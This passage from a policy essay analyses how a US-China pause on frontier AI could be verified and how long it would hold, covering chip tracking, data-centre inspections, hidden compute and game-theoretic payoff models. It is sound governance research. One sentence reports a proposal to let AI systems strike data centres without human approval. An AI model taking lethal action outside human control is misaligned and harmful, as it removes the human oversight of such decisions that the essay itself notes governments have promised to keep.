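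Satellites changed in the opposite direction. In the 1960s, they had only a few uses, and spies could tell one kind of satellite from another. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses relied on them for many tasks, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could just as easily sabotage it. Three attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration said in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections might reveal too much.

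Five of the episodes fall in the dead zone, and only one of them produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. That fits the theory, but the sample is small and Vaynman and Volpe did the rating themselves. States may also have wanted to keep drones and cyber weapons simply because they were useful.

### Do large training runs escape the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because nobody can tell a military model from a civilian one without inspecting how it works, and inspection could reveal secrets about the many weapons and products that use it. They suggest that governments limit what states do with AI instead of which systems they have, but acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage is done.

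This reasoning is convincing for the software in a drone or a planning system. A cap on the largest training runs is different because it applies to civilian and military projects alike, so inspectors don't need to tell them apart. They need to find large computing facilities and measure how much computing each one does. A data centre with 10,000 advanced chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can see.

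The chips themselves would be poorly suited to arms control by Vaynman and Volpe's standards. They left microprocessors out of their study because these are components, not weapons, but they expected most of the technologies they left out to be widely used and to have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. Chips are easy to hide once someone has them, but only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and their factories are hard to hide. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them.

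Large training runs are therefore easier to detect, much as warships are, at least while frontier AI needs enormous clusters. But a satellite can't show whether the chips in a data centre are training a new model, running an old one or forecasting the weather. To find that out, someone has to look inside or place a device there. That could expose secrets, because the same data centre may hold a company's best model, its customers' data and work for an intelligence agency.

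A complete shutdown of a data centre may be easier to check than partial limits. A power meter and a camera can confirm that chips are off without revealing any model, while checking that chips run only approved work requires evidence about that work. But Coe and Vaynman point out that one hidden weapon changes the balance more when everyone else has none. A pause may therefore require more certainty than a cap, even though inspecting each data centre would reveal less.

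### What could inspectors check?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that states used their declared computing as they claimed, and checking that they did no other large-scale computing, in known data centres or hidden ones. It proposes six layers of evidence: security features in chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors for things such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware measures and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed.

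| Method | What it can detect | What it could expose | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and location checks | New chips that go missing, declared chips that move | The size and location of a state's computing | Needs engineering, no scientific breakthrough |
| Data-centre inspections | Undeclared chips, chips running when they should be off | Layout, security measures, possibly models | Usable now, but takes many staff |
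| Audits of training records | False accounts of declared training runs | Code, data and models, unless both sides trust the machines that check them | Needs research |
| Cable taps and power sensors | Unexplained work in known data centres | Patterns of use, and data if a tap is insecure | Needs research and testing |
| On-chip mechanisms | Computing above a cap, unapproved work | Very little if secure, a great deal if not | Needs years of development |
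| National intelligence | Hidden sites, especially large ones | The watcher's sources, if it shows its evidence | In use, with uncertain success |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything staff know about | Whatever staff decide to tell | Ready to start, with uncertain success |

**Counting chips** works best at the factory. Inspectors would give each new chip an identity and follow it through packaging and delivery to a monitored data centre. They could then check its location remotely by having a trusted server send the chip a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that the software and several dozen servers needed for such checks would cost less than $1 million over several years.

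*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying these methods first on American export controls, where they would be useful even without a treaty. That would show whether they work against smugglers, though a government with its own engineers would be a tougher opponent. A rival could also use a register of chip locations to choose targets. States that fear sabotage or missile strikes may therefore agree to report how many chips they have long before they agree to report where the chips are.

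**Inspections of data centres** need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that such access can often replace technical methods that aren't ready. Inspections can replace those methods for detecting violations, but they expose more secrets, because an engineer who can walk around a cluster and open its servers learns much more than a sealed meter would report. Inspections therefore make the earliest agreements possible, but governments have more reason to resist them than any other part of those agreements.

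The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran suggests a compromise. Coe and Vaynman note that it provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Governments could similarly open commercial data centres to inspectors and exempt a small amount of military computing, too little to train a frontier model. Each government would then have to show that its exempt sites stayed within that limit.

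**Audits of training records** check whether a declared training run happened as described. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records which data it used in between. An auditor picks a few intervals at random, reruns the training for them and compares the results with the saved copies. This requires access to the model and its data. One way to keep them secret is to use a small cluster that both sides have vetted and physically secured, which would do the comparison and report only whether the records matched.

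Such an audit can't detect an undeclared run. Auditors would also need a record of everything a cluster did, to check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without needing processors that both sides trust. This would provide raw evidence of how a state used its computing, but someone would still have to decide whether that use was allowed.

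Software may also be able to recognise AI training from power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that one set of classifiers was 95% accurate on ordinary workloads. Nobody has systematically tested them on training that an operator has disguised as something else, which is the case that matters for a treaty.

**On-chip mechanisms** come closest to the scanner at the Soviet missile factory. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the devices on which Aarne and Petrie based their calculations about stable agreements, would put the AI chip and a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor would monitor all instructions and data entering and leaving the chip. It could count the chip's operations and issue a signed statement that the total was below the agreed cap, without revealing the model or the data. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret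 keys or disable the chip.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would let inspectors detect more violations while exposing fewer secrets. It wouldn't show whether a model was safe, but inspectors don't need to know that to enforce a cap on computing.

No one has yet built a version fit for a treaty. The designers expect early versions to compromise on security, and Ansari warns that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure. For on-chip metering in general, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have it. Even if serious work began now, enough chips would not have it until between 2032 and 2034, just before the pause that Plan A schedules for 2035.

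Who makes the device also matters, because Beijing would have good reason to suspect a back door in a monitoring chip designed in California, and Washington would have the same worry about a Chinese one. Baker and colleagues propose equipment that both sides vet and that, in some versions, can be fitted to existing chips. Suspicion would grow if the device could also switch chips off, because whoever controlled the switch could shut down a rival's economy in a crisis, so it may be better to begin with devices that only report on chip use.

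Ansari argues that treaty hardware needs to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, but doesn't have to be impossible to break into. This makes sense if a broken seal leads to a prompt inspection, but is less helpful if the owner can finish a dangerous training run while diplomats argue about the seal.

**Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers** can find activity that inspections of declared sites would miss. Satellites and spies need no permission from the target, which is why many Cold War agreements relied on them. But an agency that catches a cheater may be unable to prove it without revealing how it knows, and other countries may doubt its word.

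A secret training run involves many people, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to start soon, with narrow, non-public channels to protect other secrets. Their success would depend on how few accomplices a state needed and how loyal those people were. The defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law shows how much one insider can reveal, but it followed a family quarrel, which a treaty can't rely on. Informing on the government is also much more dangerous in China than in the United States, so Beijing might learn more from such a programme than Washington would.

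Researchers can learn a lot about American data centres from permits, company reports and the press, but Chinese facilities are harder to study from outside. So Washington would probably need more help from inspectors, and Beijing would have more to lose by letting them in. In Coe and Vaynman's extended model, where both states can arm, a severe conflict between transparency and security for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

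Several weak methods can add up to a strong one. If each of the six layers caught 30% of violations and they failed independently, together they would catch 88%. Two layers would catch 51%, more than the 32% that the running example requires. Baker and colleagues call their layers largely independent, but that may not hold against a determined state. A government that builds a secret site will probably hide it from satellites, choose loyal staff and keep its chips off the register.

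### How large a data centre could a state hide?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) give the most detailed answer so far in *How to Catch a GPU*. They separate three tasks: monitoring the chips that inspectors know about, stopping new chips from disappearing, and finding chips already hidden. They expect finding hidden chips to fail first as the computing needed for a violation falls.

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. At 1,000, its cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container. In one test with satellite images, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and intelligence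 agencies may do better.

Power records are of limited use for identifying AI data centres. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners also draw a steady load.

Ownership records can set a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that perhaps a million chips would stay unaccounted for. They don't think anyone can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively hiding it, although a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

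What such a site could do depends on the cap. Proposed limits on a single training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and suppose it achieves 40% of that during training. Reaching the cap would then take:

| Cap (operations) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
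| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A hidden site would seriously threaten a cap of 10²⁷ only if it were very large and stayed hidden for most of a year. If the cap were 10²⁴, a site too small for satellites to pick out could exceed it in a month. A strict cap might therefore seem safer but be much harder to enforce.

Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments carry out the agreed measures, and don't ask how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement. Political objections to inspectors could easily defeat an agreement before the size of hidden sites becomes the main problem.

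### What the checks would miss

**Better algorithms** reduce the computing needed for a given capability. If the requirement halved every year, a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in ten years. A fixed cap on computing would then allow increasingly dangerous systems, while a falling cap would require inspectors to find ever smaller sites.

A treaty could also try to limit AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such limits, and identifies companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as high-risk organisations because of their expertise and resources. But because an algorithm can start as an idea in someone's head, checking research means finding out what people are working on, which exposes far more than counting chips does. A few researchers with a modest cluster could also carry on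 elsewhere, and monitoring people would become less useful if AI systems did research themselves.

Developers can also spread a training run over many small sites. This used to be impractical because the chips have to exchange so much data, but newer methods need much less. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, and a hidden network would still need many chips and leave traces in internet traffic. But if the methods improve, looking for large buildings will no longer be enough. The proposed research limits might therefore extend to decentralised training, which isn't dangerous in itself but would undermine the inspections.

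Stolen and openly released models are a different problem, because someone else has already done the training. A spy can carry a model out on a storage device, and a register of chips will not reveal the theft. The new owner can then improve the model with a small fraction of the computing power originally used to train it, or use its answers to train another one. Caps on total training miss much of this unless they also cover later training. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten review sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for later training. Inspections could make theft more likely if they weaken the security around the models.

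Chip controls would still limit how many copies of a model a thief could run at once, and some of the most worrying uses, such as automating AI research, could require a great many copies. But unlike frontier training until now, running copies doesn't require one enormous cluster, so a state could spread them over hundreds of ordinary-looking sites, each too small to attract an inspector's attention.

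## How long can a pause last while computing power grows?

Chip factories keep making chips during a pause in AI development unless the agreement also covers them. If it doesn't, a state that breaks the agreement in its third year has far more compute than one that breaks it in the first month. Gan built the model behind the running example to work out how long two rivals can maintain a pause under those conditions.

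### The pause under test

The model tests Plan A, the central proposal of *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, released this year-by-year scenario in July 2026 and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, describes its terms. Under the plan, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that each side can audit. In the early 2030s they raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. Once the pause begins, they use their existing AI systems to work on alignment. China agrees partly because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

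The planners have their own reasons to avoid a long pause. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. The planners also expect to locate only 98.5% of existing chips, though they calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's worry, by contrast, would remain even if both governments wanted the agreement to last and knew where every chip was.

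### Where the four payoffs come from

Each payoff in the running example is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by what the state has if it does, minus the cost of its choice. With survival worth 1 and strategic control 4, as before, this gives:

- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Mutual restraint is therefore worth 1.5 more to each state than mutual racing. Lower risk accounts for 0.9 of that, and the remaining 0.6 is money saved on development. A government that expected to lose new medicines or economic growth because of a pause would estimate a smaller gain.

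The order of R and S also matters, because the threat to restart holds the agreement together. A state that catches its rival cheating can wait, for a payoff of 0.6, or restart, for a payoff of 1.0. Restarting recovers half of strategic control, which adds 1.2 after allowing for the 40% risk of catastrophe, but further development subtracts 0.6 and the added danger to the state's survival subtracts 0.2. The rival can see that restarting has the higher payoff, so it should believe the threat.

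### How much monitoring is enough, and who will pay for it?

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times a month that it would expose a secret programme. If the response window is w months, the chance of exposing a breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Complying is then at least as good as cheating when

m ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R)) / w.

The logarithm measures the temptation to cheat. In the example it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, which corresponds to the 32% chance of timely detection the example already required. The formula also takes time into account, so if the window is halved, inspectors have to work twice as fast to keep the same 32% chance.

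Monitoring also costs money. Gan sets the price at 27m for each state, and neither will pay more than C − R, because above that it would be better off racing. With C − R at 1.5, m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. Both requirements can be met only if the window is at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.89 months. Below this critical window, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither government would be willing to pay for them.

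A 32% chance of catching a breakout is enough to make cheating a bad choice, but a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even with a 12-month window, the most the two states would spend gives only a 49% chance of catching it. A government that doubts its rival's ability to weigh these odds, or to control its own generals, would want a higher chance of detection than this agreement can fund.

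### Why the window shrinks when the gap does not

In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows, and the follower has to close the last part of the gap with its own, much slower research. Gan based the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time on the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at 4–8 months and gives a guess of about a year for China to catch up. The 81% is the value that makes the model reproduce those figures, and nobody has measured it.

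During a pause, both countries keep the AI they have, so the gap stays the same. But in the model, compute doubles every six months, and research capacity doubles every year because research has diminishing returns. A secret programme launched after two years therefore starts with four times the research capacity of one launched on the first day, and covers the same distance sooner.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Affordable (1.5 or less)? |
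|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months, but the window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, each government would rather race than pay for the inspections that would keep the other from cheating, even though neither has cheated and the gap between them looks the same as it did at the start.

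If negotiators write a fixed time limit for detection into the treaty, that limit could become too long as computing power grows. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret programme would be fast enough if it began in the first month of the pause, but a year later the follower would overtake the leader before they found it.

The speed of AI progress itself hardly affects when the agreement ends. When Gan doubles the length of the dangerous period at full speed, from 18 months to 36, and refits the model, the agreement lasts until month 19.1.

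### Cheaper inspections, faster responses, shared safety research

The cost of monitoring and the time a state needs to restart its programme after a finding both matter far more. The table shows the last month in which both governments would still support the agreement, for a planned pause of 36 months.

| Price of monitoring | Immediate restart | One month to restart | Two months to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
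| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As assumed | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never | Never | Never |

At half the assumed price and with an immediate restart, the agreement effectively lasts for the whole pause, because after month 31.8 the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed. At the full assumed price, each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months. This is a reason to keep teams and data centres ready during a pause, though a rival might struggle to tell readiness from preparation for a breakout.

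An agreement can also last longer if it makes compliance more valuable. In Gan's version, both countries commit to the leader's level of safety research and verify it, and the follower drops back to its own lower level if the agreement fails. This raises only C. In the simulations, it reduces the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Applying the same proportional cut to the example's 10% risk raises C from 2.5 to 2.6 and lowers the critical window to 5.44 months, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9.

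Checking a safety programme also adds to the cost of monitoring. The extension remains as long as that cost rises by less than 27%, which seems plausible if the same inspectors do both jobs. It is less clear what they would check. They could count the hours and chips spent on safety research, but the benefit comes from what the researchers learn.

### Rivals that are closer together

The main example has a clear leader, and its long window depends on the follower's reliance on copying. Gan tries several ways of making the two countries more alike:

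| The rival | Window at the start (months) | Agreement lasts until month |
|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, 81% of progress from copying | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months behind, 41% from copying | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months behind, equal compute, no copying | 4.4 | Never starts |
| Level, and 6 months of secret progress is decisive | 6.0 | Never starts |
| Level, and 9 months is decisive | 9.0 | 5.7 |
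| Level, and 12 months is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Level, and 18 months is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

When the two sides are level, a cheater moves ahead on the first day. If just being ahead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. The last four rows instead cover the case where a breakout is decisive only after enough secret progress, measured in months of full-speed development at the pace possible when the pause began.

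Deterring a rival that has equal compute and is six months behind takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the price of monitoring would shorten the critical window to 3.45 months, which is short enough for an agreement with that rival to start, but by Gan's formula the agreement would last only about five months.

The agreement would also end sooner if the leader could expect more than half of strategic control in an open race, because the follower would then gain less from cooperating and more from cheating. It would end in month 10.8 if the leader expected 55%, and in month 2.9 if the leader expected 60%. If the follower had the 55% share instead, the agreement would last until month 25.7.

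Plan A would itself narrow the gap between the two countries. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a generally sympathetic critique from the research organisation Forethought, notes that the plan makes AI algorithms public and brings China nearly level with the United States in compute. By 2040 China would have 20% of the world's compute and the United States 35%. The rows for level rivals may therefore describe Plan A's pause better than the main example does.

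### When restarting is too dangerous to threaten

The example uses risks of 10%, 20% and 40% to represent the stakes as governments see them. These are much lower than the risks in Gan's simulations, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time.

With 80% instead of 40%, restarting after the follower cheats recovers strategic control worth only 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, but brings losses 0.6 greater than waiting does, even before counting the added danger. The leader would do better to let the follower go ahead. The follower knows this, so it has no reason to fear being caught, and inspectors can't deter it however good they are.

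Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes credible. The agreement works only from then until month 10.4, when the shrinking window ends it.

This means that for the first half-year, both states would have to hold back without an effective threat against cheating. They could do the first six months of safety research before they pause, or rely on some other penalty. A government might also hold back because it fears the technology, but the payoffs in the example still make racing alone attractive.

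Making development less dangerous doesn't solve the problem. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a race between the two states ends in catastrophe 28% of the time. The threat to restart is then credible from the first day, but avoiding the race is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. The 18.9 months in the main example depend on a race being dangerous enough that the states want to avoid it, but safe enough that a threat to restart is credible.

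### How far to trust the dates

The cost of monitoring and the payoffs are both assumptions, and doubling that cost rules out the agreement, so month 18.9 can't be a forecast for any real treaty. The finding that the window shrinks is much better founded, because it requires only that chips accumulate, that more chips speed up research, and that a breakout takes some fixed amount of progress.

The price covers inspectors and equipment but not the risk that they might expose secrets, which Coe and Vaynman regard as the main obstacle to arms control. Including that risk would shorten every agreement in the tables. False alarms would also shorten them, but the model excludes these by assuming that every finding is true and public.

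The main example also makes the generous assumption that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader, even though the leader's compute is growing too. If that window shrinks in the same way, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the agreement ends in month 12.4. If the leader would need all 18 months of development to gain a decisive advantage, the agreement still ends in month 18.9.

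In the model, being overtaken counts as losing. But in the simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader still reaches the top level first, in month 39.6, because the leader's research is more than seven times as fast. A follower that cared only about finishing first would gain nothing by cheating. The example fits cases where a state can use a temporary lead straight away, for instance to break into its rival's networks.

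The pause in the model also starts earlier than Plan A's, when AI can automate machine learning engineering rather than when it nears the level of top human experts. In the model, research at that later level runs ten times as fast on the same compute, so a breakout from Plan A's pause could be quicker.

Finally, Gan solves the game for one review date at a time. At each date the two governments decide whether to comply, and a government that begins a breakout can't call it off. The model doesn't follow them from one review to the next, so it can't show what they would do in month 10 if both had worked out that the agreement would fail in month 19. They might renegotiate or start preparing. Gan thinks repeated renewals could make agreement easier, since each side would have more future cooperation to lose. But because mutual racing remains an equilibrium, a pause can collapse well before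 its closing date if each side expects the other to leave.

### Ending sooner or building fewer chips

One remedy is to schedule an earlier restart. Gan suggests this but doesn't solve for the best date, though the figures for the main example imply one. The agreement holds until month 18.9, and a breakout launched then takes 6.89 months to succeed. If the pause ends at about month 26, a breakout launched any later can't overtake the leader before the restart. A cheater could still gain a head start on the race that follows.

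Twenty-six months is less than half of what Plan A calls for. For a longer pause, the window must shrink more slowly, and the most direct way to slow it is to limit the growth of compute. Gan treats this growth as given and doesn't model a treaty that limits it, but reports that the agreement would end in month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months. The same equations give dates for slower growth. The dates in the table apply to a pause of at least five years, and those for 12 and 18 months are approximate.

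| Compute doubles every | Follower six months behind: lasts until month | Level rivals, 12 months decisive: lasts until month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10.9 | 8 |
| 6 months | 18.9 | 12.4 |
| 12 months | 35 | 22 |
| 18 months | 51 | 31 |
| No growth | No limit | No limit |

Plan A already slows the growth of compute. According to a supplement that Forethought quotes, compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, but only 1.3- to 2-fold a year from 2034 to 2040. At the middle of that range, compute doubles roughly every 18 months and the agreement in the main example would last for 51 of the 60 months, so Gan's headline date is too early for Plan A in this respect. But the planners also estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, whereas Gan's model assumes about three times. With their figure, the agreement would last about 37 months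 instead of 51, or about 23 if the rivals are level.

Forethought would go further and ban new data centres and chip factories at the start, while letting AI improve slowly through better software. It calls the stockpile of compute "dry tinder". It estimates that under Plan A, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so an intelligence explosion that would once have taken a year could then take less than a day. Starting with a ban also keeps more options open, because it is much easier for governments to add chips later than to persuade anyone to destroy them.

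The AI Futures Project acknowledges that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement dissolved, but it still prefers growth in compute to growth in software. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains that better algorithms leak to secret projects, while inspectors can watch and guard chips. Spare compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in words people can read. The group is also open to a version of the plan that mainly limits compute. *Additional research for Plan A*, its follow-up, lists that version as worth working out and says it would be easier to enforce.

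The case for limiting compute looks stronger under a strict pause, in which capabilities aren't supposed to rise at all. If nobody is allowed to improve the software, there are no improvements to leak, while every new chip shortens the time available to respond to a breakout. Limiting chips has an economic cost, because the chips that would speed up a breakout also serve ordinary customers. Gan's payoffs don't include that cost.

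Plan A addresses this by making the compute easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its sites as it left. Both would then have fewer chips, in roughly the same proportions as before the agreement. Gan doesn't model this either. If it worked, it would lower T, because a cheater would lose most of the compute it needed to finish the job.

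Forethought doubts that governments would actually destroy the data centres if one side cheated. Detection and attack might take days, and by the 2030s a breakout might not take much longer. The victim would also have to choose between losing its own data centres along with the cheater's and keeping them for a race in which it was already behind. The attack would have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry too, or the cheater could quickly rebuild, and by then these might make up most of both economies. Forethought suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems that would bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. Both governments would then have to trust AI with the kind of decision that many governments have promised to keep in human hands.

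## Is agreement easier between equals or when one side leads?

In Gan's model, evenly matched rivals can usually sustain a pause for less time than a leader and a follower that depends on copying. But Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that evenly matched rivals have the most to gain from cooperating. They were responding to DeepSeek's r1 model, which many people in Washington took as a reason to race harder. Goldstein and Salib doubted that China had caught up with the United States, but argued that if it had, both countries should race less.

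One analogy for the AI contest between the United States and China is a 10-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts ten miles away, has good reason to run. Two runners who start level should call the race off if they can. Similarly, if the two countries are level, each has a serious chance of ending up permanently dominated, so a government averse to that risk should prefer to keep the present balance.

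### What a lead does to each side's interest in a deal

The earlier break-even calculation can test this, with the present balance worth 1, winning worth v, and defeat and catastrophe both worth 0. If both states race, p is again the chance of catastrophe, and q is now the leader's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The expected value of racing for the leader is (1 − p)qv, so it prefers an agreement when this is below 1. The table gives the highest q at which the leader still prefers an agreement.

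| Value of winning (v) | No shared danger | 20% chance of catastrophe | 40% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 83% | Any |
| 2 | 50% | 63% | 83% |
| 3 | None | None | 56% |

A leader's chance of winning is at least 50%, so "none" means that even evenly matched rivals would rather race. Being evenly matched therefore favours an agreement only if governments fear defeat more than they want victory, as Goldstein and Salib assume, or if they also fear a catastrophe.

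A leader that rejects an equal deal may still accept an unequal one. With v at 1.5, no shared danger and an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.2 to the leader and 0.3 to the follower. An agreement that gave them 1.5 and 0.5 would leave both better off. Whatever the leader's chances, the race is worth (1 − p)v to the two states together and the agreement is worth 2. If the states can adjust the terms, for instance by setting unequal limits on compute, a lead mostly affects how they divide the benefits.

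The comparison so far has been between an agreement and an open race (C with R). The argument that agreement is harder between close rivals is about the temptation to break an agreement rather than keep it (T against C). Gan's figures for level rivals show that this argument depends on small leads being decisive.

Goldstein and Salib discuss races with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the last. An AI that is 5% better might capture an extra 5% of world output, and one that is 10% better might capture an extra 20%. They concede that a state already well ahead in such a race should race harder. A state that is level with its rival has little to gain from a small extra effort, especially if the rival matches it.

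In the footrace model, by contrast, winning by an inch brings the whole prize, so a little extra effort is worth most when the runners are level. If AI resembles the footrace, states that are level gain the most from a truce but are also the most tempted to cheat on it. If AI has momentum instead, a truce is easier to keep when the states are level, but they have to reach it before either gets far ahead.

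Goldstein and Salib propose a joint frontier AI laboratory, led by one American and one Chinese chief executive and controlled equally by the two governments. Both countries would get the strongest systems at the same time, and inspectors would mainly need to confirm that nobody else had anything better. But each state would also have the best possible starting point for a secret programme of its own.

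### When does a gap make rivals reckless?

The distance between rivals also affects how dangerous an open race is, and so how much an agreement is worth. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology in three stages. At any point, each can wait or deploy what it has. A state at stage one can deploy only a basic version, which it barely understands. A state at stage two can deploy the basic version fairly safely or a stronger version at greater risk. At stage three, deploying the technology is safe and wins the contest. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing lowers a state's payoff by e, which represents the enmity between the two and is always less than 1.

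Let w be the chance that deploying the basic version ends the contest, in victory or disaster, and d the chance that it causes a disaster when a stage-two state deploys it. For certain ranges of the other values, the outcome depends on e times w:

- If ew is no more than 2d, both states wait until the technology is safe, and there is no disaster.
- If ew is somewhat higher, a tie is more dangerous than a gap. The follower waits while it is behind, but once it catches up, both states deploy the basic version.
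- If ew is higher still, a gap is more dangerous than a tie. The follower deploys a version it barely understands, because it has little other chance of winning. If it caught up, it could deploy something equally powerful with less risk.

The threshold of 2d comes from comparing two risks. If a stage-two state's deployment ends the contest, the probability that it does so through a disaster is d/w. If two states are level and both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so the expected harm to each is e/2. With d at 1% and w at 14%, they wait only if losing is at most a seventh as bad as a disaster.

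Between bitter rivals, danger is therefore greatest when the follower is behind but still capable, because a follower with no hope gives up and one that has caught up can take more care. The United States and China probably fit the first case better than the other two, which raises the value of an agreement between them. The model leaves out agreements, so it doesn't show that they would reach one.

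Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%, and neither does if it is above about 20%. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both to deploy it. A leader that shares half-finished safety research could make its follower bolder in the same way. The problem is smaller between bitter enemies, who may deploy dangerous systems anyway.

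### Does it help to know who is ahead?

Stafford and colleagues assume that both states know who is ahead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study what happens when they don't. They add luck to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance (capability minus safety level) and on m, the race's decisiveness. When m is zero, both states are equally likely to win, whoever leads. As m grows, the slightest lead becomes enough to win.

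With m at 6, a state level with its rival has a 50% chance of winning, and improving its performance by 0.1 raises this to 65%. The same improvement takes a state already 0.5 ahead from 95% to 97%. The level state therefore has much more to gain from cutting corners.

Telling each state how capable its rival is makes them compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but makes them cut safety drastically if they turn out to be close. In an example with high enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, sharing this information makes the race safer on average when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. In the extreme case, where any lead wins, two equally capable states put nothing into safety and disaster is certain. With enmity at 0.9, a capability lead of 0.45 cuts the risk of disaster to one half, and a lead of 0.9 removes it.

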